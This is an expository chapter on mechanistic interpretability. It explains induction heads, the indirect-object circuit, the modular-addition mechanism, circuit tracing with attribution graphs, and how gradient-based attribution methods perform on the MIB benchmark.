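Several circuits can fit the same behaviour, so readers of a circuit explanation need to know which inputs it covers and how the researchers tested it. For a handful of behaviours, researchers have worked out the steps in enough detail to answer both questions. Some of these explanations cover a single prompt, and one covers every input its network can receive. Most fall in between, and Molnar's distinction between local and global explanations has no term for them.

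### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) to find out how far the discovery extends. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers and continues "ABABA" in three steps.

1. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. Each B now carries the information that an A came before it.
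2. At the final A, the induction head attends to tokens that came after an earlier A. Both Bs match.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, a B and a later A start out with no information in common. The first head has to provide this shared information.

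The rule works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs don't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also reports that earlier patterns in the context determine where these heads attend, and that the type of the attended token does not predict where they attend.

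Olsson and colleagues also proposed, more broadly, that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They define in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, and they measured it by comparing the model's loss (prediction error) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. In-context learning improved sharply during the same short stretch of training in which the heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers call this evidence strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

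Later work has found another candidate, function-vector heads, which produce a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats them as a distinct mechanism from induction heads, although the two are correlated. The narrow claim about copying has held up better than the broad one. It applies to any text in which a sequence recurs, but it describes only one of the many operations that contribute to the next token.

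### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit for completing "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" covers a narrower range of text in more detail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads as part of it and sorted them into seven classes.

1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Tom" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, provide the same information by attending to "left", the word after the first "Tom".
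2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") attend to the second "Tom" and pass the information on. This steers the next heads away from both occurrences of "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and copy "Anna" to the output.

The model thus appears to exclude the repeated name rather than directly select the one that occurs once. The other two classes, which are less expected, are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when a researcher disables the regular name movers.

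Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names and measured the effect on the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Patching three late heads made this difference drop sharply, so they identified these heads as the name movers. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they simulated what each one would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "Tom", as the account predicts.

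#### How complete is the circuit?

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average and left the MLP layers alone. The full model's mean logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can do well on this score even if parts are missing. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.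 The circuit therefore describes the main route to "Anna" well but leaves out other parts of the model that can produce her name.

Its range is also narrow, because the test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, so the apparent strength of the behaviour may depend on how researchers choose sentences and define success.

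The model's accuracy changes when prompts depart slightly from the templates. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, a second mention of the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this with passages such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day", followed by a sentence in which John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead of Mary, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction was right, though the researchers admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the original task doesn't cover.

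### Modular addition on every input

Researchers could check an explanation of one small network on every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 30, the answer is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

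The network turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, which are like the positions of hands on a dial.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these to find the position for the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
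4. The network adds up these scores over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates some candidates. For 100 + 30 with k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998. With k = 35, 17 scores 1 again while 25 scores −0.990. If the two frequencies have equal weight, 17 totals 2 and 25 totals about 0.01.

The evidence for the formula is unusually thorough. It explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple function of sines and cosines at one frequency, and accuracy stayed the same when Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' values with the function's. When they removed every other frequency from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise. Removing the ten directions that carry the five frequencies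 made the network worse than uniform guessing.

Knowing the mechanism also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to get new ones right. Accuracy on new pairs rose abruptly after around 10,000 passes through the data. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and found that the rotation mechanism had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came as training removed the memorised answers.

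*Neural Network Interpretation*, a chapter in an early web edition of Molnar's textbook, says there is "no chance that we humans can follow the exact mapping" from input to prediction, because a prediction may involve millions of weights and operations. Nanda's network has about 226,000 parameters, and nobody follows those one at a time either. But a reader can work out with a calculator why the network answers 17, and the same four steps apply to all 12,769 pairs. If "exact" means reproducing every logit, the textbook's statement is true even of this network, because the formula is an approximation. The statement is wrong if it means that people can never understand how a network gets from its inputs to its answers. No comparable explanation exists for models that process ordinary text, and the circuit for "Anna" falls well short of one.

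An explanation that covers all inputs to one network need not cover other networks trained on the same task. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results when they varied the network's depth and the prime modulus. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later studies obtained different circuits by changing the training settings. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the Fourier method elegant but specific to modular addition. Molnar's "global" refers to the inputs of a single model, so an explanation can be global in his sense whether or not it applies to other networks or tasks.

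### Circuit tracing

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network. Researchers at Anthropic wanted a method they could apply to almost any prompt in a large model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe such a method and demonstrate it on an 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token.

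#### Building a replacement

An SAE doesn't show how learned features in one layer produce those in the next, because a nonlinear MLP layer stands between them. A transcoder solves this by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input, by way of a few active features, so it can take the layer's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

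aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ), then ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the predictions accurate while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million.

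Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations because their features can write to many layers. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version merged them. But merging may hide steps that the model really takes. In the same example, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the merged graph leaves out.

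Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model that can run on any text. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of cases. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often is a weak basis for explaining the whole model.

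Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the divisors it uses to rescale activations, and the error in each of the transcoder's predictions. Then they freeze the patterns and divisors at the recorded values and add the errors back. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

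Freezing has a second advantage, which is that active features now affect each other linearly. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the strength of the source and w is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If aₛ is 3 and w is 0.4, the source contributes 1.2 to the target. All the contributions to a target add up to its value before the threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in the loan model, but here the values belong to learned features, and the weights depend on where the heads attended in this particular text.

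Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand.

#### The acronym example

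Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. In the graph, separate paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym also support the output. The researchers grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different forms and contexts, because only the initial D matters here.

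The researchers tested the graph in the original model by reversing the sign of each group's features and measuring the change in other groups. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA". These results support the paths in the graph, although the attention patterns were also frozen during the test.

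#### A surrogate for one prompt

An attribution graph, like a LIME explanation, describes a substitute for the model on one input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. For example, the linear approximation of x² at x = 3 is 9 + 6(x − 3). At 3.1 it gives 9.6 instead of 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25.

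For each input, LIME fits a new approximation of only the model's outputs, using input features such as words. Circuit tracing instead uses a transcoder trained once on a broad range of text, so the same learned feature can appear in the graphs of many prompts. The edges in these graphs are hypotheses about steps inside the model. LIME doesn't describe those steps, so predicting the model's outputs well would be enough to justify its approximation.

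The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model on its prompt because the researchers added the errors back in, so the match is no evidence that the graph's steps are right. To test the steps, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph with the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model (a rank correlation of 0.72). When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are a better guide to short steps than to long chains.

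#### The cost of frozen attention

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is a textbook case of induction, but the attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the new one. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that word, which is the important question, because the method freezes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for such prompts.

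Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing explanation of attention scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Each score, before the head converts it into a weight, is a sum of products between features at the attending token and features at the attended one, so researchers can list the pairs of features that contribute most. In the "Sally" prompt, one set of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to the next word, "Sally", as a previous-token head would. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from those heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

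This is induction, but it differs slightly from the rule for "ABABA", which ignores what A and B mean. The intervention also covered about 3–10% of the model's heads rather than a single pair. Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores better than the resulting weights, because a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores.

### Global weights and the addition circuit

An attribution graph is local in Molnar's sense, but the transcoder behind it also contains connections that don't depend on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these global weights. The simplest kind, a virtual weight, measures how well the direction that one feature writes matches the direction that a later feature reads:

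V = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · e

The vectors d are what the earlier feature writes at each layer before the later feature, and e is what the later feature reads. V covers only direct effects through the residual stream, so it omits anything that attention heads carry between tokens.

The list of these weights should be a wiring diagram of the replacement model, but most of it is hard to read. Because the features are in superposition, nearly all of them overlap a little. Two features may have a large virtual weight between them even though no ordinary text activates both. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games.

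One remedy is to give more weight to features that are active together:

V′ = V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the two features, and E is the average over a dataset. The adjusted list for the games feature made much more sense. But the adjustment can move connections with tiny original weights up the list, and it handles inhibition poorly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and their connection disappears from the list.

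The other remedy is to study a small domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were easy to interpret. For 36 + 59, the computation has two main branches:

- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5.
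- **Size:** features for the approximate size of each number activate others that promote answers near 92.

Together, the branches produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, so the last digit changed while the size branch stayed mostly intact.

The transcoder needs features for pairs of digits as an intermediate step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two inputs. A feature's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from the two inputs, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, where the answer isn't 5.

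Haiku's parallel shortcuts look quite different from the single procedure in Nanda's network. The difference may partly reflect the method, since Ameisen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found rotation-like representations of numbers in language models. From examples of ordinary text, the team also first thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct this mistake because they could plot the feature's activity for every pair of numbers, which is impossible for a feature related to, say, refusing a request.

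"Global" therefore needs qualifying even here. The circuit was found in weights that are the same for all prompts, but researchers could read and test it only within two-digit addition.

### A second meaning of "local circuit"

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call a circuit "local" if it explains what activates a learned feature partway through the network, regardless of how many inputs the explanation covers. Their other circuits run from the network's input to its output and explain the output.

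One of their examples in GPT-2 Small is a feature in an early attention layer that is active inside square brackets. Features for an opening bracket raise its activation, and a feature for a closing bracket lowers it. In the nested text "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", one opening-bracket feature accounted for 104.1% of the activation at "1" and 314.2% at "3". The shares exceed 100% because other features lowered the activation. A single attention head carried 83.8% of these contributions on average.

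Ge and colleagues call the bracket mechanism local because it ends at an internal feature. It would be global by Molnar's definition, since it should work for brackets in any document. Their circuit for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" is global in their sense because it runs all the way to the output, but it explains a single prediction, so it would be local by Molnar's definition.

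### Levels of scope

A circuit can also apply to only some tokens of a prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, criticise automated methods that treat a component as equally relevant at every position. Wang and colleagues had avoided this problem by working by hand. In their circuit, the duplicate-token heads matter at the second "Tom" and the name movers at "to".

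Ignoring token position can hide important parts of a circuit. If a connection has an effect of 100 at one token and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the connection ranks last. Haklay and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and found that letting effects cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, whereas using different samples of sentences replaced 3.9%. For texts of varying length, they match tokens by role. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject in sentences about how long something lasted.

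A single circuit may be too coarse a description even for one task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt. For every head on the path to the answer, their method finds the signals from earlier components that the head needs to attend where it does. This explains the attention that the first attribution graphs held fixed. The circuits fell into clear clusters, which depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different signals in different clusters, so averaging over the templates had combined several ways of identifying the right name. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the circuits reused components across languages, but many signals were specific to one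 language.

The case studies so far cover the following ranges.

| Scope | Example | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Attribution graph for "DAG" | A single text |
| One prompt format | A cluster of indirect-object circuits | Sentences with the names in one order |
| One task distribution | The 26-head circuit; the addition circuit in Haiku | 15 templates; 10,000 sums |
| One operation | Induction heads | Any text in which a sequence recurs |
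| All inputs | Modular addition | All 12,769 pairs |

The table leaves out token position because it is a separate dimension. Both a graph for one prompt and a circuit for a whole task can specify that a head matters only at the last token. The endpoint is also separate. Ge and colleagues' bracket circuit, for example, covers many texts but doesn't explain any outputs. A reader who knows only that an explanation is "local" can't tell whether it concerns one text, one token or one intermediate feature.

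### Testing circuits on new inputs

Researchers can measure a circuit's scope by testing it on inputs they didn't use to find it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) does this for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. In one test, the researchers took the circuit's activations from a sentence with one structure and inserted them into a sentence with another structure and a subject of the opposite number. This controlled the verb about as well as a swap between sentences of the same structure. The circuit also worked for 36 new pairs of singular and plural verbs and after most changes to the original template. The exception was an adverb placed just before the verb, a limit that the description "a circuit for agreement" leaves out.

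*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tests whether models engage the circuit they use for sums in numerals when the same problems are written in three verbal formats. Whether they did helped to predict which formats were hardest, which models handled them best and which individual problems a model solved. A model that didn't engage the circuit almost always failed in the verbal format, but one that did could still fail.

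## Benchmarks of input-attribution techniques applied to internal parts

Researchers found many of the circuits described so far by patching one part of a model at a time and interpreting the results by hand. This is impractical for a model with millions of connections, so many researchers now compute a score for how much each part contributed to an output. They largely use the techniques that textbooks teach for scoring inputs such as words, pixels and table columns. If these techniques work as well inside a network, students who have learned them already know part of what circuit research requires.

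### The same techniques for three kinds of score

Zhang, Han and colleagues make the strongest case for such a transfer in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They compare attribution to input features, to training examples and to components such as neurons and heads. For all three, a function g takes one output f(x) and gives each item a score: φᵢ(x) for input feature i, ψⱼ(x) for training example j, and γₖ(x) for component k. They argue that most of the methods use perturbation, gradients or linear approximation.

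Perturbation is the simplest:

score of an item = output − output after changing that item

Suppose GPT-2 Small gives "Anna" a logit 3 higher than "Tom". An analyst hides the second "Tom" and the lead falls to 1, so that word scores 2. Patching one attention head reduces the lead to 1.5, so the head scores 1.5. If the analyst retrains the model without one news article and the lead is 2.9, the article scores 0.1. Zhang and colleagues list many such parallels, including these:

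| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, one item at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Perturbation, averaged over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Single gradient | Gradient × input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the last row are especially similar. LIME removes words, Datamodels removes training examples and COAR removes components. Each then fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and uses the coefficients as scores. The textbook tree separates LIME from COAR because LIME doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a student who relied on the tree could easily miss that they work in nearly the same way.

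Zhang and colleagues find the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods useful for choosing an input-attribution method but not for comparing all three kinds of attribution. In their view, component attribution is always model-specific because somebody has to define the components. They also acknowledge that some methods, such as those based on SAEs, fall outside their three techniques.

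Some of the parallels are loose. The paper groups Integrated Gradients, TracIn and path patching together because all three follow a path, but Integrated Gradients goes from a baseline input to the actual input, TracIn goes through the stages of training, and path patching goes along connections in the network. Even where the arithmetic is identical, a technique that works on inputs could fail on components, because components affect one another in ways that words in a prompt do not.

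### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate model run for each component on each prompt, so n prompts and k components take on the order of n × k runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sentences would take about 144,000 runs.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper estimate that uses gradients. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on a second, counterfactual prompt. Let m be the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits. Activation patching measures m(a′) − m(a). For a small enough change, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so

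m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Subtracting m(a) from both sides gives attribution patching:

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The estimate is the change in activation (a′ − a) times the gradient. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The 1,000 sentences now take 3,000 passes, regardless of the number of components in the model. If a is an input and a′ is zero, the formula becomes gradient × input with the sign reversed.

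Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

#### Where one gradient fails

If m(a) = a² and patching changes a from 0 to 1, the true change in m is 1. But the gradient, 2a, is 0 at the starting point, so attribution patching predicts no change. If patching instead changes a from 1 to 0, the gradient at the starting point is 2, so the method predicts a fall of 2, but the true fall is 1.

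Averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations solves the problem. The gradient is 0.5 at 0.25 and 1.5 at 0.75. The average is 1, and multiplying it by the change in a gives exactly 1. Two points are enough here because the gradient of a² rises at a constant rate, but other curves may need more.

This is the Integrated Gradients calculation, with an activation in place of the input and a counterfactual activation in place of the baseline. Researchers use two versions inside networks. One blends the activations, as in the example, and repeats the process for each layer. The other blends the two prompts' input embeddings and computes all later activations from the blend, which takes fewer passes.

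Errors of this kind occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimates for connections with the results of activation patching and reports a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that give low scores to components that matter (false negatives). A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring components would not discover these mistakes.

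### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track uses four tasks:

- indirect object identification, as in the sentence about Anna and Tom
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
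- multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as the colour of a box just described as brown
- school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a harder set

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark doesn't test every model on every task, partly because explaining how a model does a task is of little use if the model can't do it. GPT-2 Small, for instance, got only 3% of the science questions right. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task. The benchmark also includes a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit for indirect object identification.

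#### Two scores for a circuit

Each method ranks a model's connections. The evaluators keep the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replace everything outside the circuit with its value from a counterfactual prompt. For each circuit C, they compute

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit, a circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

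The benchmark combines these values into two scores, with k as the proportion of connections kept:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the full model, so lower is better. A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 5 in the example above has a faithfulness of 1.25, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0, so a CPR well above 1 does not indicate a closer match.

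#### The ranking

The table averages the published scores over the 11 combinations.

| Method | Related technique for inputs | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with averaged gradients, blending inputs | Integrated Gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP with averaged gradients, blending activations | Integrated Gradients | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP with a single gradient | Gradient × input | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Averaged gradients for neurons instead of connections | Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 |
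| Information flow routes | None | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Random ranking | None | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Techniques borrowed from input attribution work inside these models. Averaging gradients improved CPR considerably, as the a² example suggests, but made little difference to CMD. Information flow routes did much worse. This method looks for similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, and uses no counterfactual prompts. Scoring neurons worked less well than scoring connections, probably because keeping a neuron means keeping all its outgoing connections, which quickly uses up the budget.

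Activation patching of every connection, which the gradient methods approximate, took too long to run on all but three combinations of model and task. It had the best CMD on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small (0.02) but a poor one on the same task in Qwen (0.49, compared with 0.02 for the leading method). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method was so slow. They also note that the effect of removing each connection separately may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

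The score for the small transformer with a known circuit is the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. Averaging gradients over blended activations scored 0.81, but averaging them over blended inputs scored 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 for a single gradient. The method that did best in ordinary models was therefore not the best at recovering the known circuit.

Combining methods raises CPR further. In a shared task based on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) averaged the scores of three gradient methods and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. Average CPR on three combinations rose from 1.59 to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03.

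### Parts that compensate for one another

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, looked for places where patching and gradients both give misleading results because parts are tested one at a time. One such place is inside the attention head. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens have values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the first token's attention score, its weight moves to the second token, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. Removing both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

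Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and proved that it also makes the gradients of the important scores very small. They found cases in every input they examined. Their method, GIM, changes how the gradients are calculated in three ways:

- It recomputes the attention weights in the backward pass as if they were more evenly spread, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together.
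- It treats the divisor that rescales activations as fixed. Otherwise, removing one component makes the others look stronger.
- It halves the gradient where two quantities that depend on the same activation are multiplied.

The last change corrects the same overestimate as in the a² example. Suppose an activation X is 3, a query is 4X and a key is 5X, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to 0 reduces the product by 180, but the gradient at X = 3 predicts a reduction of 360. Halving that prediction gives the correct value of 180.

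GIM had an average CPR of 2.13 on the benchmark, compared with 1.56 for gradients averaged over blended inputs. The two methods had about the same CMD, so GIM's circuits favoured the right answer more strongly but didn't match the model more closely overall. Edin and colleagues think this may be because GIM is better at separating helpful components from harmful ones, a distinction that CMD doesn't measure.

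They also used GIM to score the words of prompts in seven models, on six datasets that included yes-or-no questions, film reviews and hate speech. If the scores are accurate, removing the highest-scoring words should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. GIM beat gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in nearly all cases, but AttnLRP, another method adapted to attention, sometimes did better than GIM.

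This is more direct evidence for transfer than a table of similar formulas, because one correction helped with both inputs and circuits. Edin and colleagues used two of the word-scoring datasets to choose how much to spread the attention weights, and even kept the same setting for circuits. But they tested the contribution of each of the three changes only on words, where the experiments took less compute, and assumed the results would hold for circuits.

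They also caution that the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. If someone wants to know the effect of changing only one attention score, the correct answer in the example is that it has no effect.

### SAE features and neurons

The benchmark's second track tests units rather than connections, using the standard of causal abstraction. A researcher looks for the part of an activation vector that holds one variable of a proposed algorithm, such as the carry in addition. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the researcher has found the right part, copying its value from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

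Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up the vector. Distributed alignment search trains new directions to match the variable. Two other methods learn which existing units to swap. One selects individual entries of the vector, which the benchmark calls neurons, and the other selects features of publicly available SAEs. A baseline swaps the whole vector. For some of the variables, the table shows the percentage of the model's answers that matched the algorithm's, averaged over layers.

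| Variable and model | Trained directions | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Position of the right answer in easy ARC questions, Llama | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's language, Gemma | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |

SAE features scored below neurons for every variable in the table, though only slightly for the two facts about cities. SAEs are meant to supply better units than neurons, so this result counts against them. Trained directions usually did best, so the result doesn't refute the idea that models represent properties as directions. However, that method has an advantage because it learns its directions from the variable it is supposed to find, and trained maps can also pick up parasite features. The scores for the carry may be low because these models have no "carry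 the one" variable.

#### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Many of the benchmark's "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. The axes matter inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features.

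The prompts came in pairs, such as "The parents", which should lead to "are", and "The parent", which should lead to "is". A good circuit had to pass two tests in Llama-3.1 8B. Keeping only the circuit should preserve the model's preference for the right verb, and removing only the circuit should destroy that preference.

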